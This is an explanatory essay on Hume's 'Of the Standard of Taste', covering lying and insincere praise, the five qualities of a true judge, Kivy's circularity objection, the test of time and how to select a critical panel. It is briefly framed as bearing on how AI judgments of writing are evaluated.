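# Hume's standard of taste and the ideal critic as a benchmark for AI evaluation

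## What is Hume's standard of taste?

A standard of taste is a way of settling whether a work of art is good when people disagree about it. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume found one in the shared verdict of well-qualified critics, whom he called true judges, and he listed five qualifications that a true judge must have. Philosophers still argue about nearly every step of the essay, because Hume held both that beauty is a feeling in the person who looks or reads and that some people's opinions about beauty are better than others', and these claims are hard to reconcile. His proposal is now useful for evaluating AI systems, because people ask them whether their poems and essays are good, and developers use them to grade writing. Evaluating those judgments requires someone to know what a correct answer would be.

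It is hard to say what would make a judgment about a poem true or false. Suppose a man shows a friend a weak poem he has written, and she tells him it is excellent, though she too thinks it is weak. She is insincere, but has she said anything false? If she were an engineer telling him that a bridge was safe, the answer would depend on whether the bridge could carry its load, whatever she believed about it.

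### Falsehood, insincerity and lying

A statement is false when the world is not as the statement represents it, regardless of the speaker's state of mind. Insincerity is a mismatch between what a speaker asserts and what the speaker believes. Marsili writes in *Lying and Insincerity* that sincerity "is measured against the mind, not against the world".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as the most widely accepted one. On that definition, to lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it, even if the statement turns out to be true.

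Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall" is the standard example of a lie that turns out to be true. During the Spanish Civil War, Fascist guards interrogate a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, about the whereabouts of his comrade Ramon Gris. Ibbieta thinks Gris is hiding with his cousins, so he lies and tells the guards to look in the cemetery, where Gris happens to be. Conversely, someone who is honestly mistaken says something false without lying. For example, a politician might announce that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believe it, when there are no such weapons.

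Some philosophers object that a statement that turns out to be true cannot be a lie. Marsili reports two considerations against this view. In studies, ordinary people classify insincere but true assertions as lies. Also, an honest mistake is not a lie even though it is false, so it would be odd if luck could turn an attempted lie into honest speech. The requirement that a liar intend to deceive is more heavily disputed. Several philosophers now drop it from the definition and require only that the speaker genuinely assert the statement, taking responsibility for its truth. These disputes rarely matter for flattery, because a flatterer normally asserts the praise and hopes the other person will believe it.

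Linguists once presented people in Ecuador with a case of this sort. Teresa tries on a new dress and asks her husband Jacobo whether it looks good on her. He says yes, though he thinks it is ugly and too tight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats his answer as a white lie, and white lies are lies on the traditional definition, so we can classify the answer as a lie without deciding how the dress looks.

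Insincerity also comes in degrees. A reader who has skimmed a poem and formed no view of it may call it excellent just to please, without thinking the praise false. Philosophers, following Harry Frankfurt, call this bullshitting, and they disagree about whether it counts as lying. Marsili proposes that a speaker is insincere when more confident that the statement is false than that it is true. Praise can also exaggerate to different degrees, since someone can think a poem decent and call it superb. "Insincere praise" here means any praise that states a higher opinion of a work than the speaker holds.

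Under the traditional definition, a person lies only if she believes her statement is false, so she cannot lie by saying something she thinks is neither true nor false. Suppose the poet's friend calls his poem excellent but is convinced that "excellent", said of a poem, is never true or false. By this definition she has not lied to him, although she has certainly misled him about how the poem struck her. Philosophers call a statement truth-apt if it can be true or false. Whether verdicts about beauty are truth-apt, and whether Hume thought they were, is still in dispute.

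### An essay written to fill a volume

Hume wrote the essay in some haste. He had planned a volume of new essays but, on the advice of Philip Stanhope, removed two, on suicide and on the immortality of the soul. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, his publisher told him the remainder was too slim to print, bind and sell, so he wrote a piece on taste to make up the length. Over the next twenty years he made nearly two hundred corrections to it, mostly to the punctuation, but did not change the argument.

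Hume begins with the fact that tastes differ, and adds that they differ more than people notice. Everyone who speaks the language praises elegance and simplicity in writing and condemns affectation, because praise and blame are part of what those words mean. The agreement disappears when critics have to say whether a particular book is elegant. Hume thinks the opposite happens in science, where disputants explain their terms and are surprised to find that they agreed all along. So the poet and his friend could agree entirely on the value of an excellent poem and be no closer to knowing whether the poet has written one.

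Hume thinks people naturally want a standard to settle questions of taste. It might be a rule that reconciles everyone's feelings, or at least a decision that confirms one feeling and condemns another. His essay offers general rules about what pleases as a candidate for the first, and the verdict of qualified people as a candidate for the second. In *Not Circular*, Windsor (2023) calls the choice between them perhaps the central problem in interpreting the essay. He favors the verdict, partly because Hume spends most of the essay on the people who give it.

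### Sentiment, judgment and the proverb

In this essay, Hume nearly always uses "sentiment" to mean "feeling", as Jonathan Bennett explains in his modern-English version of Hume's *Four Essays* (2006). The relevant feeling is the pleasure or displeasure a work causes, whereas a judgment is a belief about a matter of fact.

Hume first sets out a sceptical argument that rests on this difference. A judgment refers to something beyond itself, so it can be wrong. If a thousand people hold a thousand different opinions on the same matter of fact, only one of them can be correct, and the only difficulty is finding out which. A feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so if the same object causes a thousand different feelings, all of them are "right", because none represents anything in the object. On this view, beauty is not a quality of things but "exists merely in the mind which contemplates them",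 and it varies from one mind to the next. Looking for real beauty is as pointless as looking for the real sweet or the real bitter, when the same food may taste sweet to one person and bitter to another. The proverb that there is no disputing about tastes would then be correct, and everyone ought to be content with their own feeling and not try to correct anyone else's.

Hume attributes this argument to "a species of philosophy", which makes it sound like an opponent's, but he accepts much of it. A few pages later he says in his own voice that beauty and deformity, even more than sweet and bitter, are not qualities in objects. He rejects the last step, from the claim that no feeling is false to the claim that no one's taste is better than anyone else's. If the sceptic is right to take that step, the only mistake the poet's friend can make about the poem is to misreport her own pleasure in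 it.

Hume answers the proverb with another piece of common sense, that some works are plainly better than others. He thinks it is as extravagant to claim that John Ogilby was Milton's equal, or that John Bunyan was the equal of the essayist Joseph Addison, as to claim that a molehill is as high as Tenerife or a pond as extensive as the ocean. Ogilby was a seventeenth-century translator whose versions of Virgil and Homer were a stock joke among later poets. Some people do prefer him to Milton, but nobody pays attention to them. Readers treat tastes as equal only when the works being compared are close in merit.

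This appeal to how people behave is not a proof, since a determined sceptic can reply that readers are intolerant of unusual tastes. But it puts the burden of proof on the sceptic, because hardly anyone who repeats the proverb is prepared to apply it to Milton and Ogilby.

### The rules of art and the test of time

To explain how one feeling could be better than another, Hume looks for regularities in what pleases people, which he calls rules of art. These are general observations about what has pleased readers and viewers in all countries and ages, and he insists that nobody can work them out by pure reasoning. The Italian poet Ariosto seems to be a counterexample, because he breaks the rules and delights people anyway. Hume answers that Ariosto pleases by the force and clarity of his expression and by his natural pictures of the passions, which make up for his improbable stories and constant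 interruptions. If people turned out to enjoy the interruptions themselves, then the interruptions would not be faults, and critics would have to give up the rule against them, because the rules have to fit what pleases people.

Hume gives almost no examples of a rule. Elsewhere in Hume's writings, Windsor finds the rule that painters and sculptors must balance their figures, because a figure that seems about to topple suggests falling and pain.

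One person's pleasure on one occasion is poor evidence of a work's merit. Hume compares the feelings involved to small springs in a machine that the slightest disturbance can upset. He treats reading almost as an experiment, which will mislead unless the reader chooses a suitable time and place, is calm, and attends properly to the work. Lasting admiration, or the test of time, is better evidence. Homer pleased Athens and Rome two thousand years ago and still pleased Paris and London in Hume's day, through every change of religion, government and language. Authority or fashion can keep a bad poet popular for a while, but foreigners and later generations will not admire him. They can also be fairer to good writers, whose neighbours may envy them or know them too well.

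Hume infers from Homer's lasting appeal that human minds are made to find certain qualities pleasing and others displeasing. When a pleasing quality fails to please someone, he suspects a defect in that person, just as a man with a fever does not trust his palate and a man with jaundice does not trust his eye for colour. Hume's argument relies heavily on the comparison with colour. He takes colour to be "merely a phantasm of the senses", yet people call the way a thing looks in daylight, to a healthy eye, its true colour. A quality can therefore depend entirely on perceivers, and there can still be a right answer about whether a thing has it, provided that one specifies which perceivers count and in what conditions.

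Hume's own examples did not all pass his test. Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* was very popular throughout the eighteenth century; *Hume, Newton and 'the Hill called Difficulty'* (1978) mentions a publisher who in 1799 was selling what purported to be the 121st edition. Samuel Johnson thought the continued approval of mankind was the best evidence of the book's merit, which is Hume's own criterion. Yet Hume put Bunyan beside Ogilby as a writer whom only "pretended critics" could prefer. One can take this as evidence against Hume's judgment but in favour of his test, since the test leads to a better assessment of Bunyan than a very well-read man reached himself. It also shows how confident a cultivated critic can be when he is mistaken.

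### The wine, the key and the leather thong

If the same qualities please nearly everyone, Hume has to explain why people disagree so much. His main explanation is that most people lack delicacy of taste, which he defines with a story from *Don Quixote*.

Sancho Panza boasts that good judgment in wine runs in his family. Some people once asked two of his kinsmen to judge a large cask of wine that was highly regarded because of its age and vintage. The first tasted it, thought about it, and called it good, except for a slight taste of leather. The second was just as careful and also approved, but noticed a taste of iron. The company laughed at both. When they emptied the cask, they found an old key with a leather thong tied to it at the bottom.

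The wine corresponds to a work of art, and the tastes of leather and iron to qualities so slight, or so mixed with others, that most people miss them. The kinsmen are critics with delicacy of taste, which Hume defines as having organs so fine that nothing escapes them and so exact that they perceive every ingredient. The people who laugh are the pretended judges, whose taste is dull. The key with its thong corresponds to the rules of art, because a critic can produce them in public to show that he was right. If nobody had emptied the cask, the kinsmen's taste would have been just as delicate, but they would have had a harder time proving it.

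Hume explains how citing a rule is supposed to correct a bad critic. We show him a principle that people generally accept, illustrate it with examples in which he feels its force, and then prove that it also applies to the disputed work, where he felt nothing. He has to conclude that the fault is his. Suppose a reader admires a sonnet padded with idle adjectives to fill out the metre. We could show him doggerel that does this so crudely that it irritates even him, and then go through the sonnet with him line by line. He can no longer put the disagreement down to a mere difference of taste, since his own taste has condemned the same padding elsewhere.

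In Hume's story, finding the key proves that there was iron and leather in the cask, but not that they make a wine worse. Windsor points out that the parable lacks any link between detecting an ingredient and judging the quality of the whole. When people argue about a poem, they argue about this link. A critic can prove that four lines contain eleven adjectives, and the poet can answer that he likes adjectives. The rules of art have to connect that feature of the poem with people's displeasure, and they can do so only if the poet shares the displeasure in plainer cases. If he honestly does not, Hume's procedure cannot convince him.

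Hume also changed the story. MacLachlan notes in *Hume and the Standard of Taste* that in Cervantes one kinsman tries the wine with the tip of his tongue, the other only sniffs it, and nobody laughs at them. Hume made the tasting more ordinary and added the ridicule, which turns a tall tale about sharp senses into a conflict between a few good judges and a crowd. MacLachlan finds the result awkward because the kinsmen are a minority whom the majority derides, whereas the bad critic in Hume's application loses the argument because he disagrees with what people generally accept. Hume could answer that the bad critic is not simply outvoted, since he gives way to a principle he has already felt for himself. But that principle came from general agreement in the first place, so the answer still relies partly on the majority.

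### The five qualities of a true judge

Delicacy is the first of the five qualities, and Hume describes a characteristic way that critics fail when they lack each one. A critic without delicacy responds only to the more obvious qualities of a work and misses the finer touches. Hume remarks that we test a palate with a mixture of small ingredients, rather than with strong flavours, to see whether the taster can still pick out each one. In a poem, the strong flavours might be the rhyme and the subject, and a small ingredient might be a rhythm that falters in the third stanza.

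Practice means long experience with a particular art. At a first encounter, a person's feeling is obscure and confused, and the most he can do is call the whole work beautiful or ugly, and even that with hesitation. With experience he learns to distinguish its merits and to feel how much praise or blame each part deserves. Practice also includes returning to the same work, because a first reading brings a "flutter or hurry of thought" that hides how the parts are related, and because a florid kind of beauty pleases at once but soon grows dull.

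Hume thinks a critic has to compare works to judge them, so somebody who has read only one poem cannot know whether it is good. Even the coarsest painting has some brightness of colour and some likeness to its subject. Hume grants that these are beauties as far as they go, so a person who had never seen anything better would admire the painting greatly. Only someone who knows the best work of that kind would find the same painting painful to look at. A critic who has made no comparisons admires the most frivolous beauties, which Hume thinks are better called defects. A friend who has few poems to compare it with may therefore sincerely call a poor poem excellent.

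To be free from prejudice, a critic must judge a work from the right point of view, which takes more than an open mind. An orator speaks to a particular audience, with its own opinions and interests, and a critic from another country or century has to put himself in that audience's place before he can judge the speech. When a work addresses the public at large, the critic must forget that he is the author's friend or enemy and consider himself "as a man in general". A prejudiced critic keeps his own point of view. He condemns in a foreign book what its own readers admired, or he reads as a rival, and Hume says that all his natural sentiments are perverted. Prejudice therefore affects what the critic feels as well as what he says. A reader who is fond of a poet, for example, may sincerely enjoy a poem more than it deserves.

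Good sense, or strong sense, is the capacity to reason well. Hume hesitates to call reason a part of taste, but he thinks taste cannot work without it. Good sense keeps prejudice in check and allows the critic to hold all the parts of a work in mind and see whether they fit together. It also allows him to consider the work's purpose. The purpose of oratory is to persuade, of history to instruct, and of poetry to please, and a work is better or worse depending on how well it serves its purpose. Even a poem contains some chain of reasoning, and the characters in a tragedy have to think and act as such people would. A critic without good sense cannot discern the beauties of design and reasoning, which Hume ranks highest.

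The five qualities of Hume's true judge are of different kinds. Windsor observes that only delicacy belongs to taste proper. Practice and comparison are procedures for improving it, while good sense and freedom from prejudice are general virtues of the mind that taste often needs. The difference matters for identifying a true judge, because it is easier to check how much a critic has read than how delicate his taste is.

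### The joint verdict

Critics who have all five qualities are rare, Hume says, even in the most polished ages. He calls their "joint verdict", whatever place or period they live in, "the true standard of taste and beauty". He does not explain why the verdict has to be joint, but his wine story suggests a reason. Each kinsman noticed something the other missed, so neither met the full definition of delicacy, and only their two verdicts together gave a complete account of the wine.

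Later philosophers often call Hume's true judges "ideal critics", though Hume never uses the phrase, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The phrase suggests a perfect evaluator who may never have existed. Hume's text allows that reading, but he seems to be describing actual people when he says that men of delicate taste are easy to recognise in society by the soundness of their understanding, and that they win others over to the works they admire.

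Hume expects readers to ask where such critics can be found and how to tell them from pretenders. He answers that these are questions of fact, not sentiment. People may argue at length about whether a critic has good sense or is free from prejudice, but they can use evidence, as they would in any other factual dispute. Many readers have suspected that this is circular, arguing that one must already know which works are good to recognise a good judge. Hume thinks it is enough for his purpose to have shown that people's tastes are not all on an equal footing.

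Hume even claims that matters of taste are easier to settle in practice than matters of science. He argues that Aristotle, Plato, Epicurus and Descartes had each been displaced by a successor, while readers still admired Terence and Virgil without dispute. The comparison is less convincing today, because few people outside classics departments read Terence for pleasure (Homer would have been a safer example) and the sciences have accumulated many results that nobody expects to give up.

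### Differences that are nobody's fault

Hume admits that his standard cannot settle every disagreement. People differ in temperament, which changes as they grow older, and in the manners and opinions of their time and country. When two people disagree for these reasons and neither lacks any of the five qualities, neither is to blame and no standard can decide between them.

Hume observes that a young man with warm passions responds to love poetry, while an older one prefers reflections on how to live. A reader's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus, the historian of Roman tyranny, at fifty. "We choose our favourite author as we do our friend", Hume writes, because the author's temperament resembles our own. Some readers like the sublime best, and others prefer playful mockery. Readers also differ in how much they mind faults: some cannot forgive a single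 blemish, while others will pardon twenty for one fine passage.

Such differences affect how much people approve of a work, but Hume does not think they can completely erase the boundary between beauty and deformity. He also thinks it is almost impossible not to prefer writing that suits one's temperament, but that a critic who approves of only one kind and condemns the rest is mistaken. For example, a reader who prefers Tacitus at fifty can still recognise that Ovid is good.

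Cultural differences work similarly. Ancient poems contain princesses who fetch water from the spring and kings who cook their own dinners, which modern readers need some effort to get used to. An educated reader can make allowance for such customs, but a common audience often cannot. Hume compares rejecting these poems to throwing out the portraits of our ancestors because of their ruffs and farthingales. He does not extend this allowance to morality. If a poet describes vicious conduct without marking it as vicious, Hume counts this as a real deformity in the poem, and he sometimes finds it even in Homer. He may excuse the poet, who knew no better, but he cannot enjoy the work. He thinks a reader who is confident of his moral standard is right not to bend it for any writer.

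The manners of an age are difficult to separate from its morals because the two come mixed together. Hume offers no test for telling justified moral confidence from the prejudice he tells critics to put aside.

Blameless differences in taste complicate the case of the flattered poet. If his poem is weak as Ogilby is weak beside Milton, true judges would reject it, and his friend's praise contradicts both the standard and her own opinion. But if he has written a good love poem, it might leave her cold because she is by temperament a reader of Tacitus. If she thinks little of it and calls it excellent to be kind, she is just as insincere as before, but the true judges might agree with what she said. If their verdict can make praise true, she is like Ibbieta, who meant to mislead the guards but sent them to the right place.

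## Can true judges be identified without already knowing which works are good?

Even if the joint verdict of true judges could show that the friend's praise was correct, she and the poet would still have to find some true judges. The best-known objection to Hume is that nobody can find them without already knowing which poems are good. Peter Kivy gave the objection its standard form in a 1967 paper that Windsor quotes. According to the objection, Hume's account is circular because it identifies good works as those that good critics approve, good critics as those who have the five qualities, and critics who have the five qualities as those who approve good works.

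A poet might say his poem is good because a certain critic admires it. If a friend asks why that critic's opinion counts, the poet says the critic has delicate taste. If she asks how he can tell, he says the critic admires good poems such as this one. His argument is circular because it assumes that the poem is good, and someone who hated the poem could defend a hostile critic in the same way.

### Which qualities depend on good works

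Hume's account is circular only if people cannot recognise the five qualities of a true judge without first deciding which works are good. Kivy and Windsor agree that people can recognise good sense and freedom from prejudice independently. One can test a critic's reasoning on questions unrelated to art. One can also check whether a critic is related to the author, or whether his opinion changes when someone changes the name on the title page.

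Kivy thought that we do need to know which works are good to tell whether a critic has enough practice and experience of comparison. Hume's wording encourages this view, since he writes of practising on a "species of beauty" and comparing "degrees of excellence". Windsor replies that Hume uses "beauty" and "excellence" for artistic value in general, which a work can have in a very low degree, and which Hume finds even in vulgar ballads. A critic who had compared only masterpieces would also not know how harshly to judge a bad poem. A reviewer of *Reading David Hume’s “Of the Standard of Taste”* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests a simpler solution: define the range of works by artist, school or subject. For example, we can find out whether a critic has read widely in the Elizabethan sonnet without knowing which of the sonnets are good.

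Delicacy of taste is much harder to identify. Hume describes it at one point as a "quick and acute perception of beauty and deformity", and we cannot check whether a critic perceives beauty unless we know where the beauty is. Windsor gives two reasons why it is not enough to test whether critics detect what is really there, as the cask tested Sancho's kinsmen. First, many of a work's ingredients depend on the perceiver's imagination. A trained musician, for example, hears an octave as well as the separate notes, and a novel offers the senses almost nothing but print. Second, a delicate critic also has to feel pleasure or displeasure at what he detects, and the cask did not test that.

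Kivy looked for evidence of delicate taste in people's emotional lives. Hume says that delicacy of taste closely resembles delicacy of passion, which means responding strongly to good and bad events in life, so perhaps people who feel joys and insults keenly will also respond keenly to poems. But Hume also advised people with delicate passions to cultivate their taste, as a pleasure that would make up for their sorrows. Windsor infers that Hume did not expect them to have good taste already. Ordinary experience supports this inference, since many people who are easily moved to tears are also moved by bad films.

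### Living with the circle

Some philosophers accept the circle but deny that it matters. Jeffrey Wieand points out that it concerns how we know who the true judges are, not whether there are any. Their verdicts could make some works beautiful and others ugly even if nobody could reliably identify the judges. This is correct as a point of logic. Someone was the tallest person who ever lived, for example, though nobody will ever know who.

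Windsor answers that a standard nobody can apply is useless in practice, as Wieand concedes, and that we would have no reason to believe it exists. The second point is more damaging because Hume held that an idea has meaning only if we can trace it to experience. We believe in a tallest person because we have measured other people, but we have no similar grounds for believing in delicate judges until we have identified at least one.

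James Noxon thinks the circle is harmless because it describes what happened. Works survive because connoisseurs admire and protect them, and connoisseurs earn their reputations by appreciating those works. This history is plausible, but Hume was trying to justify preferring some people's taste to others'. A school of astrologers could also preserve the texts its masters admired and choose its masters for admiring those texts, but this would give nobody else a reason to consult astrologers.

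### From old masterpieces to new poems

Windsor's own answer is that Hume avoids the circle because lasting admiration identifies some good works before anyone has decided who the true judges are. People can derive the rules of art from those works and use those rules to test a critic's delicacy. Once a critic has passed often enough, his verdict is evidence of how good any work is, including a new one.

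For example, Windsor imagines two visitors to the National Gallery in London who disagree about which of two Caravaggios is better, the *Supper at Emmaus* of 1601 or the later *Salome Receives the Head of John the Baptist*. The visitor who prefers the *Supper* has not noticed that the receding hand of the disciple with outstretched arms is much too large. When his companion points it out, he has to admit that he missed it. If this happens with painting after painting, he should conclude that her taste is more delicate than his. He can still think the *Supper* is better, because one bad hand does little harm to a great painting.

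The example also shows why we can't identify true judges just by seeing who likes the masterpieces. Nobody doubts that the *Supper* is a great painting, so admiring it does not show that a visitor sees more in it than anyone else.

*Hume's Key and Aesthetic Rationality* (Sverdlik, 1986) presents Hume's procedure as a deduction: a certain property makes a work bad, this work has the property, and therefore this work is bad. An opponent can look for the property and not see it, or he can see it and give up the rule. A drinker might agree that a metallic taste is a serious defect in wine, then find it interesting in this particular wine. Sverdlik thinks people have often given up rules this way in the arts, as with Shakespeare's neglect of the Aristotelian unities and Steve Reich's rejection of musical "drama". The first visitor could likewise have said that the large hand gives the disciple's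 gesture its force.

Windsor accepts that the rules have exceptions. Distorted proportions may be a blemish in an Italian baroque painting but not in a cubist one, so he thinks Hume was wrong to say that the bad critic "must" conclude that the fault is his own. This makes the rules more believable, but someone has to judge when an exception applies, and people with different tastes will judge differently.

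Immanuel Kant denied that any rule could compel someone to find a thing beautiful. Arnold Isenberg later developed a similar view, which Sverdlik illustrates with El Greco's *The Burial of Count Orgaz*. On this view, a critic who praises the wavelike contour of four figures in the painting is telling people where to look, not claiming that wavelike contours are good in general. Sverdlik thinks the dispute over whether such praise depends on a general principle reaches an impasse. Nobody would agree that a painting they had never seen must be good because it has wavelike contours, yet without some general principle it is hard to see why the contours are a reason to praise this one. If Isenberg is right, a critic could still earn trust by repeatedly pointing to things that others then come to enjoy. But this would be weaker evidence of delicacy, because suggestible people will enjoy almost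 anything a confident critic points out.

### Why Hume seems to have two standards

The title of Hume's essay refers to one standard of taste, but he seems to offer two, the rules of art and the joint verdict of true judges. Wieand takes the rules to be the standard, because true judges can be wrong and there must be something for them to be wrong about. He treats their verdicts as a practical guide to the rules. Timothy Costelloe also thinks the rules are Hume's standard, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three that he drew from Hume's remarks on poetry. A poem should depict what is familiar or at least plausible, its ideas should cohere, and it should be simple and not over-ornamented. These rules would exclude some bad poems, but many dull poems must satisfy all three.

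Shelley (1994), in *Hume's Double Standard of Taste*, argues that Hume had reasons to want both rules and the verdicts of true judges as standards. A rule applies to every work that has a given property, whereas a verdict settles only the dispute that the judges considered. A rule is also harder to evade, because someone who disagrees with a hundred true judges can still hope that the next one will side with him and show that the difference is blameless. However, Hume only explains how one might discover the rules, while he describes the qualities of a true judge in detail. Shelley concludes that Hume prefers the rules but places his confidence in the verdicts.

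Windsor thinks the reverse is true. If we use the rules to identify true judges, we cannot be more confident in the judges than in the rules. Hume prefers judges' verdicts to rules because rules assess a work only piece by piece. A rule about proportion can show that the disciple's hand is out of proportion, but a judge must weigh that flaw against the rest of the painting.

In *Hume's Aesthetic Standard*, Galgut (2012) compares true judges to judges in certain common-law traditions. In common law, judges' decisions become part of the law that later judges apply, and Galgut holds that the verdicts of true judges largely constitute the rules of art. Windsor objects that true judges cannot constitute the rules if we need those rules to find the judges. The legal comparison makes this problem easier to see, because a state appoints its judges and we can identify them without asking whether their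 rulings are right. Nobody appoints critics in this way, except perhaps editors and prize committees, and then we would have to ask how they knew whom to choose.

More recently, *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) interprets Hume as holding that the judges' joint verdict is the standard because it includes blameless differences, not because the judges converge. But finding the judges in the first place requires independent evidence of their delicacy, and of these proposals only Windsor's explains where that evidence could come from.

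Even so, the critics we find will be imperfect. Shelley argues that if the joint verdict is the standard, a true judge can never be wrong. No living critic meets that condition, and if true judges are only ideal, nobody can ask them for a verdict. In practice we have to consult people who come close to the ideal, and Sverdlik points out that their imperfection limits their authority in any single case. A specialist in Chinese pottery may have a blind spot for one particular vase. Opinion also doesn't always converge smoothly as people become better qualified. Someone who gets to know a little more classical music may decide that Tchaikovsky, whom he used to think great, is showy and shallow.

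### How reliable is the test of time?

Windsor's reconstruction works only if lasting admiration is good evidence of merit, and Caravaggio himself is a difficult case. He fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century, and people often blame attacks by Giovanni Baglione, a rival painter and biographer. His reputation did not recover until the early twentieth century, so anyone who applied Hume's test in 1850 would have left him out.

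Robson, in *Aesthetic Testimony and the Test of Time*, would not count Caravaggio's long neglect against the test, because he thinks that only passing it is informative. A work may fail because it was lost, or because critics dismissed it over the artist's sex, race or class. This seems right, but it creates a problem for Windsor, since the rules of art come only from the works that passed. Robson argues that canonical works by privileged artists are still very likely to be good, because most works by privileged artists never become canonical. Even so, a collection of good works can be a biased sample. If most surviving poems are by men with a classical education, alluding to Virgil may look like a rule of art.

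People usually credit Caravaggio's recovery to a critic, Roberto Longhi, which makes the test look less independent of critics than Windsor needs it to be. Windsor answers that it doesn't matter who starts the admiration, as long as it becomes general and lasts. Robson instead requires agreement among "suitable" critics, independent enough not to be copying one another, and deliberately leaves open what makes a critic suitable. That is reasonable for his purposes, but it would make Windsor's argument circular again, because we need the test to find suitable critics. Windsor therefore has to rely on the public as a whole, which also admires painters whom critics generally dismiss, such as Thomas Kinkade.

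Kinkade was an American painter whose work is popular with the public and unpopular with critics. Windsor suggests that he may not be a counterexample either, if in two centuries people have forgotten him and still admire Caravaggio. This is a fair defence of the test, but it does not help anyone judge a Kinkade now. Robson sticks to judgments that have lasted for well over a century, and he insists that the admiration must last, not just the work. William McGonagall's poems, for example, are still in print more than a century after his death because they are so bad.

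Robson defends the test mainly by arguing that most sources of error do not last. No one who sees a Sophocles play today is biased by friendship or rivalry with him. Psychologists have found stranger influences too. In one study, right-handed people tended to prefer paintings with the main interest on the right, while left-handed people preferred it on the left. Such influences should mostly cancel out over several centuries, as many different people see a work in many different circumstances.

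An error that reinforces itself would not cancel out, however, and preferring what is familiar may be one such error. In a 2003 experiment, the psychologist James Cutting briefly showed students famous and lesser-known Impressionist paintings, with the lesser-known ones appearing four times as often. These students then preferred the lesser-known paintings more often than students who had not seen them beforehand. Cutting concluded that museums and publishers help maintain the canon by reproducing the same pictures. If he is right, some works may have lasted because people kept seeing them.

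Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *How do you know if ‘bad’ art really is bad?*, describe an experiment that suggests the opposite. They repeatedly showed people paintings by Kinkade and by the respected Victorian painter John Everett Millais, then asked how much they liked the paintings. People liked the Kinkades less after repeated viewing, but this did not happen with the Millais paintings. Meskin and colleagues infer that the effect of exposure depends on a work's quality, and they suggest repeated viewing as a rough test of whether a picture is bad.

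The result is encouraging for Hume, but it compares only two painters, who differ in many ways besides quality. Boredom might also explain part of the result. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* describes a theory that liking first rises with familiarity and then falls, with boredom setting in sooner for simple images. According to *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images*, ratings tend to fall when people judge the same images repeatedly, and to rise when they see the images first and judge them afterwards. The Kinkade experiment used the second design, so weariness with rating pictures is a less likely explanation for the fall in liking.

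Meskin and colleagues also ran into a small version of Kivy's circle. While choosing bad art for a follow-up experiment, they considered the painter Armen Eloyan but dropped him when they came to like his pictures more. If they select bad paintings by checking that people like them less over time, they cannot use those paintings to show that people come to like bad paintings less.

### Kivy's regress

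Kivy had another objection, which would apply even if we could break the circle. When we say that a critic has good sense, we are partly describing him and partly approving of him. Hume wanted to turn disputes about value into disputes about fact, but according to Kivy he only moved the value judgment from the poem to the critic. If people disagree about which critics have good sense, they will need a standard for judging critics, and may disagree about that as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that recent interpreters tend to see this regress, rather than the circle, as the problem.

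Windsor thinks the regress stops quickly, because we can check the descriptive part by itself. If a critic claims that the murderer in a play could not have known about the will, we can look at the text and see whether the critic has reasoned correctly, even if we do not admire good reasoning.

We still need to know why these five qualities make someone a better judge of art. The philosopher Nick Zangwill argues that we could know this only if we already understood what makes one aesthetic judgment better than another. Hume's answer is that everyone agrees such a character is valuable, but Windsor doubts that everyone does. Some dance music may be best appreciated by people too drunk to have much good sense. The critic Clement Greenberg famously refused to practise with a painting before he reached a verdict. Víctor Durà-Vilà has argued that critics sometimes also need courage to champion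 a work against the prejudices of their time. And the best judge of a work may be someone who shares its author's opinions and customs, rather than someone who tries to forget their own.

Windsor suggests giving up the idea of a single universal standard. There might be many aesthetic "worlds", each with its own principles and its own qualifications for critics. This fits the way people choose critics, since an opera critic wouldn't normally be asked to review techno. But he does not explain where one world ends and another begins. If Kinkade's admirers have a world of their own, his paintings may be excellent by its standards, and the critics who despise them are outsiders. The proverb that there is no disputing about tastes would then apply only to disagreements between people from different worlds.

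### Choosing a panel

An organiser choosing an expert panel can check a lot without knowing how its members will vote. Practice and comparison are the easiest to check. She can ask candidates what they have read and for how long, and should want them to have read bad poems as well as good ones. She can test good sense with tasks that have right answers, such as following a complicated plot. To limit prejudice, she can ask about friendships and rivalries and remove the authors' names from the works. She should also vary the order of the works between judges. Robson cites research that found that the random order of performances in the Queen Elisabeth music competition affected how well musicians did, even though the judges were experts.

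Delicacy can be tested only in part. The organiser could change one word in a poem to spoil a line's rhythm and see who notices, as if she had dropped the key into the cask herself. To test whether candidates also respond in the right way, she needs poems whose merits are not in dispute, and the safest are those that readers have admired for centuries. But well-read candidates will recognise these poems and may repeat the usual opinion instead of giving their own.

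She should also choose the panel's members before she sees any verdicts on the works the panel will judge. If she removes someone for admiring a poem she thinks is weak, she is choosing good critics by whether they approve of good works, and using her own taste to decide which works are good.

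## Do qualified judges agree, and what if they do not?

A carefully chosen panel can still disagree. Hume's standard is the judges' joint verdict, so it gives no answer unless they agree. The philosopher Malcolm Budd considers this the main weakness of the theory. The five qualities make a critic attentive, experienced and fair, but Budd sees no reason why two critics with all five should feel the same about a poem. He accuses Hume of "blithe optimism" for assuming that they will.

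Shelley (2013), in *Hume and the Joint Verdict of True Judges*, defends the optimism. He argues that true judges never disagree, because of how Hume defines them, and that the test of time gives us reason to think they will agree often enough to provide a standard. He needs both claims because people who never contradict one another may still have few opinions in common.

Hume's remarks about the young admirer of Ovid and the older admirer of Tacitus look like a problem for this view. Shelley answers that Ovid moves the young man more, but both men think Ovid is good. *Hume's Standard of Taste* (2016), a blog post about the dispute, objects that Hume never says the older man thinks so.

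Shelley also considers a critic who seems to have all five qualities and still disagrees with the others. He thinks we should ask whether the other critics' feelings respond to beauty better than hers do, where beauty is whatever pleases most people whose taste is sound. The blog post gives the hard case of a very good film critic who thinks *Citizen Kane* is overblown, melodramatic kitsch. She will have seen the film several times in different circumstances, so one bad viewing can't explain her opinion. If we insisted that she is not a true judge because she dissents, true judges would always agree, but only because we had excluded everyone who disagreed.

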